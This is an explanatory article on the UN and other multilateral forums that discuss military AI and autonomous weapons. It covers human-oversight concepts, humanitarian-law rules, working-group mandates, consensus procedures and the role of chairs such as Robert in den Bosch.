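# Multilateral working groups on military AI: how they are run, what chairs and co-chairs do, and what has been agreed on human oversight

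## Human oversight of weapons and the forums that discuss it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) and older kinds of automation to find targets, plan attacks and, in some weapons, trigger the strike. Since 2014 states have met to discuss what people must still decide when a weapon uses force. The general term for this is human oversight, which covers every arrangement by which people direct, limit, supervise or review a weapon's use of force.

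The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a working group open to all parties, deals with autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly has also taken up the subject, and two voluntary initiatives outside the UN cover military AI more broadly. No forum has yet produced a binding rule on autonomous weapons. In September 2026 the GGE agreed a text, which *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) describes as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. In November the CCW parties decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but left its legal status open (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). The target date is 2028 (Arab News, *Nations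 at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

### What makes a weapon autonomous

A remotely piloted drone has a crew who may be thousands of kilometres away, but a person still watches the camera feed, picks out a particular vehicle and decides to fire at it.

Once someone has activated it, an autonomous weapon system can identify, select and apply force to targets without a person carrying out those steps. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, explains how this works in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors measure heat, movement, shape, sound or radar signals. The system compares the readings with a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target, such as the shape and infrared signature of a kind of military vehicle. If they match, the system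 strikes. The user therefore knows what type of target the weapon should hit, but not which specific one, or exactly when or where.

A weapon can fit this description without using AI. Landmines do, and so do the rapid-fire guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, at least in their automatic modes. But a drone is not an autonomous weapon just because it steers itself, and neither is a missile that locks on to a target a person has already chosen.

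Decision-support software sorts intelligence and proposes targets, and a person then decides whether to attack. The ICRC excludes such tools from its analysis of autonomous weapons, and the Geneva talks also concentrate on the weapons. In practice, the difference between these tools and autonomous weapons can be small, since a person with a few seconds to accept or reject a proposal may contribute very little to the decision. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), summarises the views that states and others sent to the UN secretary-general on military AI outside autonomous weapons. Shorter time for targeting decisions was among their main worries.

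### Where the law needs a person's judgement

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its rules matter most here, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose a commander learns that the enemy is using a civilian utility truck to carry soldiers to the front, and considers striking it on the road.

**Distinction** means that attacks may only target combatants and military objectives. The truck is normally a civilian object. It becomes a military objective only while it is being used for military purposes and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Someone has to judge whether soldiers are in it now. Under Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out much of this law, such objects are presumed civilian in case of doubt.

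**Proportionality** prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If the road runs past a market, the commander has to estimate who will be near the truck when it is hit and weigh the expected harm to them against the value of stopping a few soldiers, although the two have no common unit.

**Precautions** require "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do what is feasible to check the target and to choose a method and time that spare civilians. They must call off the attack if the facts change. Here the commander might wait until the truck has left the market, and would have to call off the attack if the soldiers got out and a family got in.

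If an autonomous weapon with a target profile for that model of truck does the job instead, the commander no longer chooses the truck. Civilians fleeing in similar vehicles could trigger a strike, a case the ICRC raises. The commander has to make all three judgements when activating the weapon, and they have to cover every strike it might make, anywhere in its area of operation and for as long as it stays active. The ICRC concludes that nobody can do this without strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings. It would allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, whose status rarely changes between activation and strike. It would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a sensor may not distinguish a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender from one about to shoulder it.

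The ICRC wants a new treaty on autonomous weapons, and part of its legal argument is open to dispute. It acknowledges that views differ on when an "attack" with such a weapon begins, and on whether each strike is a separate attack or the whole operation is one. The ICRC considers each engagement of a target an attack, starting when the weapon is activated. If the whole operation counted as one attack, a commander could arguably weigh total expected harm against total advantage, which would be a looser test. States do not dispute that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons.

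### Four meanings of oversight

Delegates who all say they favour human control may have quite different arrangements in mind.

The strictest form of human oversight is approval of each strike, in which a person looks at the specific target and authorises force against it. Remotely piloted weapons work this way, and so does decision-support software if the person really examines what it proposes. Autonomous weapons by definition strike without this approval, so requiring it for every strike would amount to a ban on using weapons in autonomous mode. Most of the bargaining therefore concerns weaker arrangements.

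Under supervision with power to stop, the machine selects targets while an operator watches and can intervene. According to the ICRC, operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time, many of the weapons are fixed in place, and most operate only where civilians are absent. Mines are the main exception, and their record led to separate treaties. The value of supervision depends on how much time and understanding the operator has. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* therefore says militaries may need to design and use these systems so that they operate at a speed humans can follow. A supervisor also needs a working communications link, which an enemy will try to jam.

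Before activating a weapon, people can limit what it may hit, where, for how long and how many times. A 2020 report by the ICRC and SIPRI, which Grounded Curiosity summarises, lists controls on these "parameters of use" as one of three types of control that militaries need to combine. The limits still hold if the communications link fails, but circumstances can change after activation, so a limit of twenty minutes over open sea gives much more assurance than one of two days over a town. A commander can fit limits to a particular operation, whereas an engineer who wrote the target profile years earlier could not know the circumstances, so human input at earlier stages cannot replace control in use.

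Review after a weapon is used covers investigation, discipline, prosecution and any changes a force makes as a result. It comes too late for the people already hit, and it assumes that somebody had enough control to answer for the outcome. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, wrote in *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019) that a commander may be formally accountable for a system yet not reasonably responsible for what it did, because the institution authorised it to operate with too much freedom. This kind of review is separate from the legal review of new weapons, which Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to carry out before they adopt a weapon.

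### From the first expert meetings to 2023

In 2013 the CCW parties asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts on what UN documents call "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). Such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* covers the process from then on. At the end of 2016 the parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Despite its name, the group is made up of government delegations, and international organisations and campaigners also attend.

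The group's best-known product is a list of eleven guiding principles. The group drafted ten in 2018 and added one more, on human-machine interaction, in 2019. The ICRC (2019) welcomed the addition. In November 2019, the CCW parties endorsed the full list and annexed it to the United Nations' *Final report* (2019).

Under principle (b), "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained" because accountability cannot pass to machines. This principle applies throughout the weapon's life cycle. Under principle (d), states must also ensure accountability, including by operating these systems within a responsible chain of human command and control.

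Under principle (c), the one added in 2019, human-machine interaction "should ensure" that the potential use of these weapons complies with international law. This interaction may take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life, and its quality and extent should depend on factors such as the operational context and the characteristics of the whole system. Other principles deal with legal review, hacking, acquisition by terrorists and the protection of peaceful technology.

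Principle (c) does not commit anyone to any one of the four meanings of oversight. A state that approves each strike can cite it, and so can a state that relies mainly on careful design and testing. The phrase "operational context" is also vague. Article 36 observed that it could mean one specific operation, or simply that the system will be used at sea. The organisation judged the principle useful "only as a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere", which seems fair. The word "judgement" does not appear in the eleven principles, although Digital Watch records that the GGE separately concluded in 2019 that human judgement is essential for lawful use.

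The principles are not legally binding, and the parties affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Their strength is that nobody objected. China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States were at the meeting that endorsed them. Later drafters could start from the principles without reopening the question of whether people remain responsible.

The group could not agree on a substantive report for 2020. In 2021 it failed to agree on conclusions, so the chair's summary went into an annex. In 2022 it spent four of the five days of its July session on its draft report. In the final version, the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), the group agreed on little more than that states, and the people who plan and conduct attacks, must comply with IHL.

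The 2023 report moved from the general idea of responsibility to limits that a commander could set. According to Digital Watch, under the report states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, should train operators, and must not deploy a system that cannot comply with international law. At the end of that year, the parties gave the GGE the new task of formulating elements of a possible instrument by 2026.

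### The forums

The GGE has had one chair at a time. It works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision, whereas the General Assembly can adopt resolutions by vote. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with Israel, Russia and the United States among those against, and one on military AI by 167 to 5. The votes show where most governments stand, but the resolutions do not bind the states that voted against them.

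The General Assembly's consultations on autonomous weapons also drew more states: 96 attended in May 2025, while 73 CCW parties took part in the GGE in 2022. Some delegations like meeting in New York because they can raise human rights and police use there, subjects that fit poorly into a treaty about armed conflict. But Bruun and colleagues found that most states in 2025 regarded the CCW as the best place to discuss autonomous weapons, with the New York consultations as a complement.

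Outside the UN, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy and the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) bring together governments that choose to join. Shared leadership occurs mainly in these voluntary groups.

| Forum | Began | Who takes part | How it decides | Who leads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGE on autonomous weapons (CCW, Geneva) | Set up 2016, first met 2017 | All CCW parties; other states, international organisations and civil society as observers | Consensus | One chair; Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands for the 2024–26 mandate |
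| General Assembly: autonomous weapons | First resolution 2023 | All UN member states; others may join informal consultations | Resolutions by vote; consultations take no decisions | No standing chair; Austria sponsors the resolution |
| General Assembly: military AI as a whole | First resolution 2024 | All UN member states; industry, researchers and civil society may join informal exchanges | Resolutions by vote; exchanges take no decisions | No standing chair; the Netherlands and South Korea sponsor the resolution |
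| Political Declaration's working groups | Declaration launched 2023 | States that endorse the Declaration | Voluntary cooperation, no binding decisions | The United States started the initiative; participating states lead or co-lead the groups |
| REAIM summits | 2023 | Governments, with companies, researchers and civil society | Each government chooses whether to endorse the summit's document | The host government; the Netherlands and South Korea started the series |

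## Setting up a group in the UN system: mandate, participants, decisions and time

A UN working group starts with a decision by a parent body, such as the annual meeting of the CCW parties or the General Assembly. The decision settles what the group will do, who may take part, how it will make decisions and how many days it will meet. Delegations bargain hard over these points before anyone drafts a rule on weapons, because the group cannot change them later on its own.

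### To discuss, to formulate or to negotiate

The mandate is the part of the decision that sets the group's task. States find it easiest to agree on a mandate to discuss, like those of the informal expert meetings of 2014 to 2016 and the General Assembly meetings of 2025 and 2026 described below. Governments that oppose new rules can usually accept such a mandate because they will not have to agree to a text at the end, and delegations new to the subject get time to learn. But these talks produce no commitments from governments, and they can go on for years.

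A group with a mandate to negotiate has to produce a particular document, often a treaty. Delegations must choose between rival wordings, and governments have a reason to send people who can make concessions. The risk is that a state that dislikes where the talks are heading will refuse the mandate, or accept it and block the result. Forty-two states were willing to take that risk by September 2025, when Brazil told the GGE on their behalf that they were ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the chair's draft. The states listed as endorsing the statement in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (Varella, 2025) include France, Germany and Pakistan, but not China, India, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States.

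The GGE's mandate for 2024 to 2026 lay between the two. The group had to formulate "elements" of a possible instrument. This lets states draft together while they still disagree about whether they want a treaty. Drafting may not resolve that disagreement, and in November 2026 the parties again left the legal status open.

### The GGE's 2023 mandate, phrase by phrase

The CCW parties adopted this mandate by consensus at their 2023 meeting. Robert in den Bosch, the group's chair, read it aloud at a briefing in New York in May 2025 (*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*) and called it "a carefully crafted formula". Most of its phrases seem to address a worry on one side or the other.

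The group's core task was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements" for a possible instrument. The word "formulate" was a gain for states that wanted rules, because a mandate only to "consider" elements could have let the group keep discussing them without drafting any.

The GGE would have worked by consensus anyway, but the mandate applies the words "by consensus" to the elements themselves. A chair cannot forward a text as the group's result if three delegations object, even if a hundred like it. Governments that were wary of new rules could therefore accept the mandate without much risk, and they would have a say in anything the group did agree.

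"Without prejudging its nature" leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. Some parties want a new protocol to the CCW, and others would accept political commitments at most. The phrase allowed them to debate the content of the rules before debating whether they would be binding. It also limited the chair, in den Bosch. The UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC had called for a legally binding instrument, and he told the New York meeting that this went beyond the mandate. The drawback is that governments must negotiate the text without knowing its legal status. A cautious government may weaken the wording in case it becomes law, while one that expects a voluntary document may accept strong wording and then resist making it binding.

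The group had to take into account "the example of existing Protocols within the Convention". The five protocols bind the states that join them, so this wording helped those who wanted a treaty. But the group also had to consider "other possible measures" and "other options", which left room for voluntary guidance or exchanges of good practice.

The mandate's wording, "building upon the recommendations and conclusions of the Group", allowed delegations to treat the eleven guiding principles and the 2023 report as settled. The mandate also required legal, military and technological expertise, but did not mention ethics. In den Bosch acknowledged that meetings elsewhere took up topics that the GGE discussed little or not at all, and attributed this to the group's narrow mandate, the urgency of the subject and the shortage of meeting days.

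The group had to report to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference at the end of 2026, but the parties asked it to finish "preferably before the end of 2025". The earlier date reflected widespread calls for speed, but it was not binding and the group missed it. The later date mattered more because review conferences, which take place about every five years, can decide what happens next, so this one could act on the report within weeks. The mandate was also the group's first to last three years, which gave in den Bosch two sessions a year to revise a single text without needing a new mandate in between.

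### Parties only, or all states

Only the 128 CCW parties can take decisions in the GGE. More than 60 of the UN's 193 members are not parties and can attend only as observers. Observers can submit papers, however. The ICRC, for example, wrote one of the five working papers that the UN's Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists for the 2026 sessions.

The main argument for keeping decisions with the parties to the CCW is that they include all the major military powers. In den Bosch stressed this in New York, contrasting the CCW with other treaties on particular weapons that some of those powers have not joined. A new agreement could also be added to the CCW as a sixth protocol, so states would not have to write a treaty from scratch.

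However, a country may face autonomous weapons on its own territory and have no vote on the rules unless it joins the CCW. Observers also depend on the parties' goodwill. Varella recalls that at past CCW meetings some states prevented substantive debate by blocking observers' participation or refusing to confirm the rules of procedure.

The General Assembly can open its meetings to a wide range of participants. When it set up a meeting on military AI for 2026, it provided for the "full participation" of all member and observer states, international and regional organisations, the ICRC, academia, civil society and industry. This allows companies that build the systems and countries that lack them to take part. However, a resolution cannot compel anyone to attend, and some of the most important invitees did not.

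### Consensus or a vote

In den Bosch defended the consensus rule in New York, saying it was better to take extra time and keep everybody on board than to reach a quick fix with little support among the militarily significant states. According to *AI in the Military Domain*, a July 2026 analysis in the online law and security policy journal Just Security, many states value consensus because it lets them easily block anything that goes against their interests, and this is why many major military states want talks on autonomous weapons to stay in the CCW.

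Critics often blame the consensus rule for the lack of progress in disarmament. A vote in the General Assembly gets around it, but the states that lose the vote can ignore the result. In December 2025 the Assembly demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems. The United Nations records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states, which would have to apply the demand, voted against it: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

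Membership and voting rules are separate choices, so a group can be open to all UN members and still work by consensus. The UN's working group on cyber security was open to all members, and the General Assembly's mandate required it to decide by consensus. According to a UN transcript of its chair's briefing to the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, the group held 11 substantive sessions from 2021 and adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025. The UN Disarmament Commission is also open to all members and works by consensus. In 2026, according to Just Security, the United States opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies, and the commission could meet only informally, to discuss its working methods.

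### How many days

The GGE had ten meeting days in 2026, five in March and five from 31 August to 4 September. A UN meeting day usually runs from 10:00 to 13:00 and from 15:00 to 18:00, so ten days provide 60 hours of meeting time.

If each of the 128 parties made one five-minute statement, a round would take ten hours and forty minutes. A year's meetings would have time for fewer than six full rounds, with almost none left for observers, the chair's explanations or the adoption of a report. In practice, many parties stay silent or absent. With the 73 that took part in 2022, a round would take just over six hours, or a full day of meetings.

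Meeting time looks tighter when a group has a text to go through. If a draft has 30 paragraphs, dividing the year's meeting time equally gives each one two hours, enough for 24 five-minute statements. A contested paragraph can take several times its share. The report also takes time, and in July 2022 it took up most of the session. In September 2026 there was no formal session on the last Friday morning, the day after a revised draft of the final report went out.

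Much of the work therefore has to be done outside the formal meetings. Delegations received the draft final report on 7 July 2026, almost eight weeks before the session that would adopt it, which gave governments time to read it and consult their lawyers and armed forces. On four mornings of that session, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran workshops at 8:30 in which delegates applied humanitarian law to realistic battlefield scenarios.

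More meeting days would help up to a point, but the parties have to approve the cost and small delegations have to staff the sessions. Just Security warns of "process fatigue" after a run of UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space, and notes that states of all sizes struggle to keep up. Extra days favour governments that can send several experts to each session.

A long mandate does not guarantee meeting time either, because the parties set the group's dates each year. In November 2025 they cut their annual meeting from three days to one, and Varella reports that it lasted 31 minutes. The parties skipped the general debate, approved the GGE's two sessions for 2026 and set the dates of the Review Conference. If one party had objected, the group could have entered the last year of its mandate with no meeting days scheduled.

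### The consultations of May 2025

The General Assembly held its own consultations on autonomous weapons in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025, under resolution 79/62. The consultations had a mandate for discussion, and 96 states attended. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament meetings, lists the speakers in *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

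After in den Bosch's briefing on the GGE, 21 states spoke individually, including China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States. Five sessions followed, on law, humanitarian concerns, security, technology and ethics. China, India, Israel and the United States did not speak in these sessions, and Russia spoke only once, on law. Austria, El Salvador and Ireland spoke in all five. The UN's human rights office briefed the session on law, and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime briefed the one on security. The military powers seem to have come mainly to talk about the GGE and left the broader debate to states and campaigners who wanted to go further.

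Delegates adopted nothing, but the meeting left a record of positions and drew more countries into the discussion. It did not lead to a rival negotiation. According to Just Security, the Assembly's December 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons called on the CCW parties to complete the elements and created no new process.

### Military AI: from resolution 79/239 to the exchanges of June 2026

The Netherlands and South Korea lead a separate track in the Assembly on military AI beyond autonomous weapons. In resolution 79/239 of December 2024, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies at every stage of a military AI system's life cycle and asked the secretary-general to collect states' views. He published the resulting report, A/80/78, in June 2025. Bruun and colleagues note that it was the first report by a secretary-general on the subject.

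Thirty countries contributed to it, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. India's ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, said their submissions reflected "universal agreement" that humanitarian law applies to military AI, and that nearly every country had warned of armed groups acquiring advanced systems. The countries disagreed about which forum should deal with military AI.

The sponsors prepared the next resolution in stages. They talked to governments one by one and in small groups, worked with a core group of states from several regions, and held open consultations, according to the UN transcript of a speech by the Dutch delegate. The Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/58 on 1 December 2025. Five states voted against it: Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024. Its delegation now objected to "the unwelcome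 and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

Under the resolution, states met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 for "informal exchanges". The agenda, UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), names no chair. UNODA ran the meeting and introduced the first session, and the Netherlands and South Korea gave opening remarks. There were 13 sessions in three days:

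- The first day covered general statements, terminology, current trends and the early stages of a system's life, from design to testing.
- The second dealt with deployment and use, then with procurement and withdrawal from service, links with other technologies such as biology and nuclear weapons, and help for countries with less expertise.
- On the third, participants presented their own initiatives, spent an hour on proposals for rules and principles, and turned to next steps.

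UNODA asked speakers to keep their general remarks to three minutes. Only 18 hours were available, and a five-minute statement from each of the UN's 193 members would have taken about 16 of them.

Human oversight came up mainly in the session on deployment and use. Among other practical questions, UNODA had asked delegations what supervision, override mechanisms or validation of decisions they thought necessary, and what they could borrow from the talks on autonomous weapons. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that many participants worried that faster combat decisions leave less time for informed human judgement. In a recent case, between February and April 2026, US forces had used the Maven Smart System, which combines data to find targets, to help select what to strike in Iran. Many speakers also insisted that humans must make any decision to use nuclear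 weapons. Singh said responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", which is close to the wording of the GGE's guiding principles.

Participants did not agree on any text addressing these concerns. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed anything binding, but most participants wanted to continue the discussions.

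The United States stayed away. Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, who campaign for free expression and privacy, add in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* that Israel and most of the large technology companies in the field took no active part either. They also argue that the choice of host narrowed the debate. UNODA deals with weapons and most of the invited experts specialised in humanitarian law, so participants said little about human rights law or the companies in the official sessions. This matters particularly for decision-support software, because its data may come from mass surveillance that began long before any armed conflict. A sponsor who wants those questions discussed needs to invite the relevant experts and give them time in the official programme, not just at lunchtime side events.

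The Assembly had also asked UNODA to give the First Committee a written factual summary. Delegations do not negotiate or adopt a secretariat summary as they do a GGE report, so no state can block it, but no state has agreed to its contents either. A later drafter can use it to find out what delegations said, but will still need to win agreement for every sentence.

### The First Committee's decision of October 2026

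The First Committee meets in October, but the CCW Review Conference would not decide on the future of the GGE until late November. In July, Just Security wrote that the sponsors could either launch a new process that might interfere with the GGE or wait for the conference's decision and lose momentum.

On 30 October 2026 the First Committee adopted a third resolution on military AI, with 171 states in favour. Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, reports that the resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. This term is looser than "open-ended working group", the format many states had favoured in June. It suggests further discussion more than drafting. The full Assembly takes the final vote on the committee's texts, normally in December.

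Meanwhile, UNIDIR launched a centre on AI, peace and security in June, and in October it announced a forum within the centre for companies, governments, academics and civil society. According to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, told reporters that the centre had received money from all five major nuclear powers. So the United States, which would not attend the Assembly's exchanges, has helped to pay for expert work on the same subject. The forum cannot agree rules for states, but it is a place to test ideas with people who are missing from the official talks.

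### One universal forum, or a forum that keeps the military powers

Just Security argues for a single universal forum, an open-ended working group that every UN member could join. The group would have a limited task, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems. According to Just Security, most states in Geneva in June wanted a new universal process at the UN.

Part of the argument is that a foreign ministry with two disarmament diplomats cannot follow the CCW, the General Assembly and the voluntary initiatives at once, so the best-staffed governments have the most influence. Separate groups may also write different rules on the same question. Singh warned in June of a "real risk of fragmentation". A universal group could also deal with decision-support software, which the GGE largely leaves aside although armed forces already use it to select targets.

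The opposing argument is that rules on autonomous weapons will do little if the states that build and use the weapons do not take part. The United States and Russia take part in the CCW, and they did not block the September 2026 text. According to Just Security, the current US administration would almost certainly not engage directly in a UN process on military AI. Russia voted against resolution 80/58 but came to Geneva and said it could accept a consensus-based dialogue that included all the major powers. China voted for the resolution and supports a new process, though Just Security expects it to be cautious about limits on its own military advantages.

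Just Security suggests that a promise to decide by consensus might make sceptics such as the United States and Russia more open to the new group. But the group would then lose the Assembly's main advantage over the CCW, which is that a majority can act, and 193 states would have a veto instead of 128. The promise might also fail to win over the United States, which objects to any UN role in governing AI and calls it a violation of national sovereignty. Just Security argues that a forum can be universal without the United States as long as every state can join, and that an absent state can come in later.

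For autonomous weapons, staying in the CCW is probably the better choice at present. The group there has a new mandate and a text that no party blocked, and a majority resolution would not bind the states that matter most. This argument weakens with every year that passes without a result. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries backed negotiations on a binding ban, enough to start a treaty on their own. Governments negotiated separate treaties on anti-personnel mines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in the 2000s after CCW talks fell short, but China, Russia and the United States have joined neither.

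No consensus forum that includes the major powers covers military AI outside autonomous weapons, so a universal process there would put little at risk, even if the United States stayed away at first. Its sponsors would still have to watch for overlap with work on autonomous weapons. The question of what a person must understand and decide arises both for an officer who has seconds to approve a target proposed by software and for a commander who activates an autonomous weapon for an afternoon. If two groups answer it in different words, governments will be able to choose the answer they prefer.

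## What a chair or co-chair does

In UN talks on weapons, the chair is usually an ambassador from a member state who continues to represent their government while doing the job. The chair controls much of the timetable and writes the drafts, but cannot make any government accept them.

A chair's formal powers are modest. The GGE borrows the rules of procedure of the CCW's review conferences, and other disarmament treaties describe a presiding officer's powers in much the same words. Under the United Nations' (2022) provisional rules for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, the president opens and closes meetings, directs the discussion, calls on delegations to speak, rules on points of order (complaints that a meeting is breaking its own rules) and announces decisions. The United Nations' (2001) draft rules for the landmine treaty contain the same list, and the president must put a proposal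 to the meeting to close the list of speakers.

The GGE's mandate, which the United Nations (2025) reprinted, also requires the group to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus". One party can therefore delay procedural decisions as well as the text of the report.

| Step | What the chair may decide alone | What needs the group's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Whether to take the job | Who chairs, and for how long |
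| Consultations | Whom to meet, when and on what | Nothing, though delegations can stay away |
| Programme of work | The proposed order of topics; informal evening meetings | The agenda and the rules of procedure |
| Speaking order | Who speaks next; rulings on points of order | Any change in observers' rights |
| Summary | All of it, if the chair issues it in a personal capacity | Any use of it as an agreed text |
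| Draft text | What goes into each draft | Every word of the final version |
| Consensus | When to ask for objections | Whether there are any |
| Report | The first draft and its structure | The adopted report, including its recommendations |

### Before the session

Regional groups of states take turns nominating the president of a CCW review conference, and the parties confirm the choice. The system depends on someone being willing to serve. For the 2026 conference, the Eastern European group gave up its turn, so the task passed to the Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of mostly developing countries. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* suggests that few delegations were willing to take the post and describes this as unsurprising after years of procedural obstruction.

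A chair can start consultations without anyone's permission. The transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) show how in den Bosch consulted delegations between the GGE's last two sessions. In March he told them he could begin meeting them one by one that same evening. In June he held two rounds of group consultations for the parties and one for observers, and three more rounds followed in August.

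Delegations still negotiated over the arrangements. Russia asked for hybrid meetings and an early draft of the report, because several government departments would have to clear it. Australia wanted the chair to circulate the topics in advance, so that delegates could consult their capitals and perhaps bring compromises. Austria pointed out that some delegations found informal meetings hard to manage, and asked for a recap of the results in the formal session.

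### In the room

When the final session opened on 31 August 2026, in den Bosch had 30 hours of meeting time left. He dropped the usual round of general statements because delegations already knew each other's positions, and proposed to start with a single paragraph. He also said he would allow each delegation at most three replies to others' remarks, of up to two minutes each, and hear them only at the end of each morning and afternoon.

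In den Bosch needed the group's agreement on the rules of procedure. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia confirmed them on the understanding that the previous session's limits on observers still applied. It warned that its consent would lapse if non-governmental participants "politicised" the work or accused a state. In den Bosch took note, promised to uphold the rights of delegations and moved to the next item. He neither accepted nor rejected the condition, which avoided an argument that could have taken up the first morning.

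In 2026, Iran and Russia wanted changes to the provisional agenda at the organisational session of the body that succeeded the UN's cyber security group. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* records that the meeting ended without an agreed agenda and the chair had to go back to informal consultations.

Speaking order can be just as sensitive. In 2024 Russia proposed that observers at CCW meetings should speak only after the parties had finished with every substantive item. Austria, the United States and several others refused, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*. Austria argued that delegations could already object to an observer's statement by raising a point of order, which the chair would then decide.

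### Summaries, drafts and the ruling that consensus exists

Robert in den Bosch, the chair, issued a summary under his own authority after the March session. He described it as an informal record of the discussion as he understood it. A chair can write such a paper quickly and frankly because no delegation has to approve it, but for the same reason no government has to stand by it later.

Chairs have more influence when they draft text. Walker and Biedenkopf (2020), in *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?*, distinguish two kinds of draft. A compilation text sets out the parties' proposals side by side, usually as options in square brackets. Delegations accept it readily, but it does little to bring their positions closer. A chair's text contains the chair's own proposed compromises. It can save months of work, but delegations can also reject it. In den Bosch's rolling text,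 which he proposed in 2024 as a synthesis of what states had put forward, was closer to a chair's text.

A chair needs only a few seconds to rule that there is consensus. Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador, was the sole chair of the UN's working group on cyber security for about five years, and Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) includes a transcript of its last meeting. Gafoor apologised for a late final draft and declined to reopen it, because any amendment would bring demands for others. He told delegates that it was up to them whether there was consensus. India, Vanuatu and Tunisia (speaking for the Arab Group) all accepted the text, although each regretted something in it. Gafoor asked if the group wished to adopt the report, saw no objection and declared it adopted.

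He invited further statements only then. The United States dissociated itself from paragraphs that mentioned gender and the UN's development goals, and delegations had three weeks to send in written explanations. This order allows a government to record its disagreement without blocking the result. It does not help if a government is determined to object, because a chair cannot declare consensus over an open objection.

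The report is the last step. In den Bosch offered to present the agreed elements either in the report's conclusions or in an annex. Austria, Brazil and Pakistan leaned towards an annex, which would keep the text together. Russia wanted the group's shared understandings in the conclusions, and the elements ended up there. Belgium had suggested wording the report so that delegations could support the text as a whole without endorsing every word, because it feared that a search for consensus would otherwise lead to many deletions.

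### The people behind the chair

The CCW Implementation Support Unit, the convention's small secretariat, circulated the chair's summary and drafts on his behalf, collected comments on the procedural parts of the report and posted the statements delegations sent in. The unit works with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, which runs the meetings' web page. The UN's head of disarmament, Izumi Nakamitsu, opened the final session with a video message urging states to reach consensus.

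The chair's national team does much of the drafting and consulting. In den Bosch said in March that he and his team were leaving with "a substantial amount of homework". At the end of the cyber talks, Gafoor thanked four colleagues and an intern by name. A government that takes the chair has to staff such a team for several years, which may be another reason the posts are hard to fill.

A friend of the chair is a delegate whom the chair asks to consult others on one part of the text. This spreads the work, and a delegate who has spent weeks looking for a compromise has a stake in defending it. In den Bosch thanked his friends of the chair in March and September 2026. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), made for a group of states, credits the friends of the chair, the chair and his team with what was then the latest rolling text.

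The French government used similar helpers at the 2015 climate conference in Paris, and deliberately chose some delegates with a reputation for being difficult. One was Venezuela's lead negotiator, Claudia Salerno, who had banged her nameplate on the desk until her hand bled at the failed Copenhagen conference of 2009. Walker and Biedenkopf's interviewees remembered her as "all smiles" in Paris, where she led the work on the treaty's preamble.

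### Separating the chair from the country

A chair's government still has interests in the talks, so usually another diplomat speaks from the country's seat while the ambassador presides, and the ambassador makes clear which role they are speaking in. When in den Bosch presented the GGE's report in September 2026, he offered his support for the next stage both as outgoing chair and "in my national capacity", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

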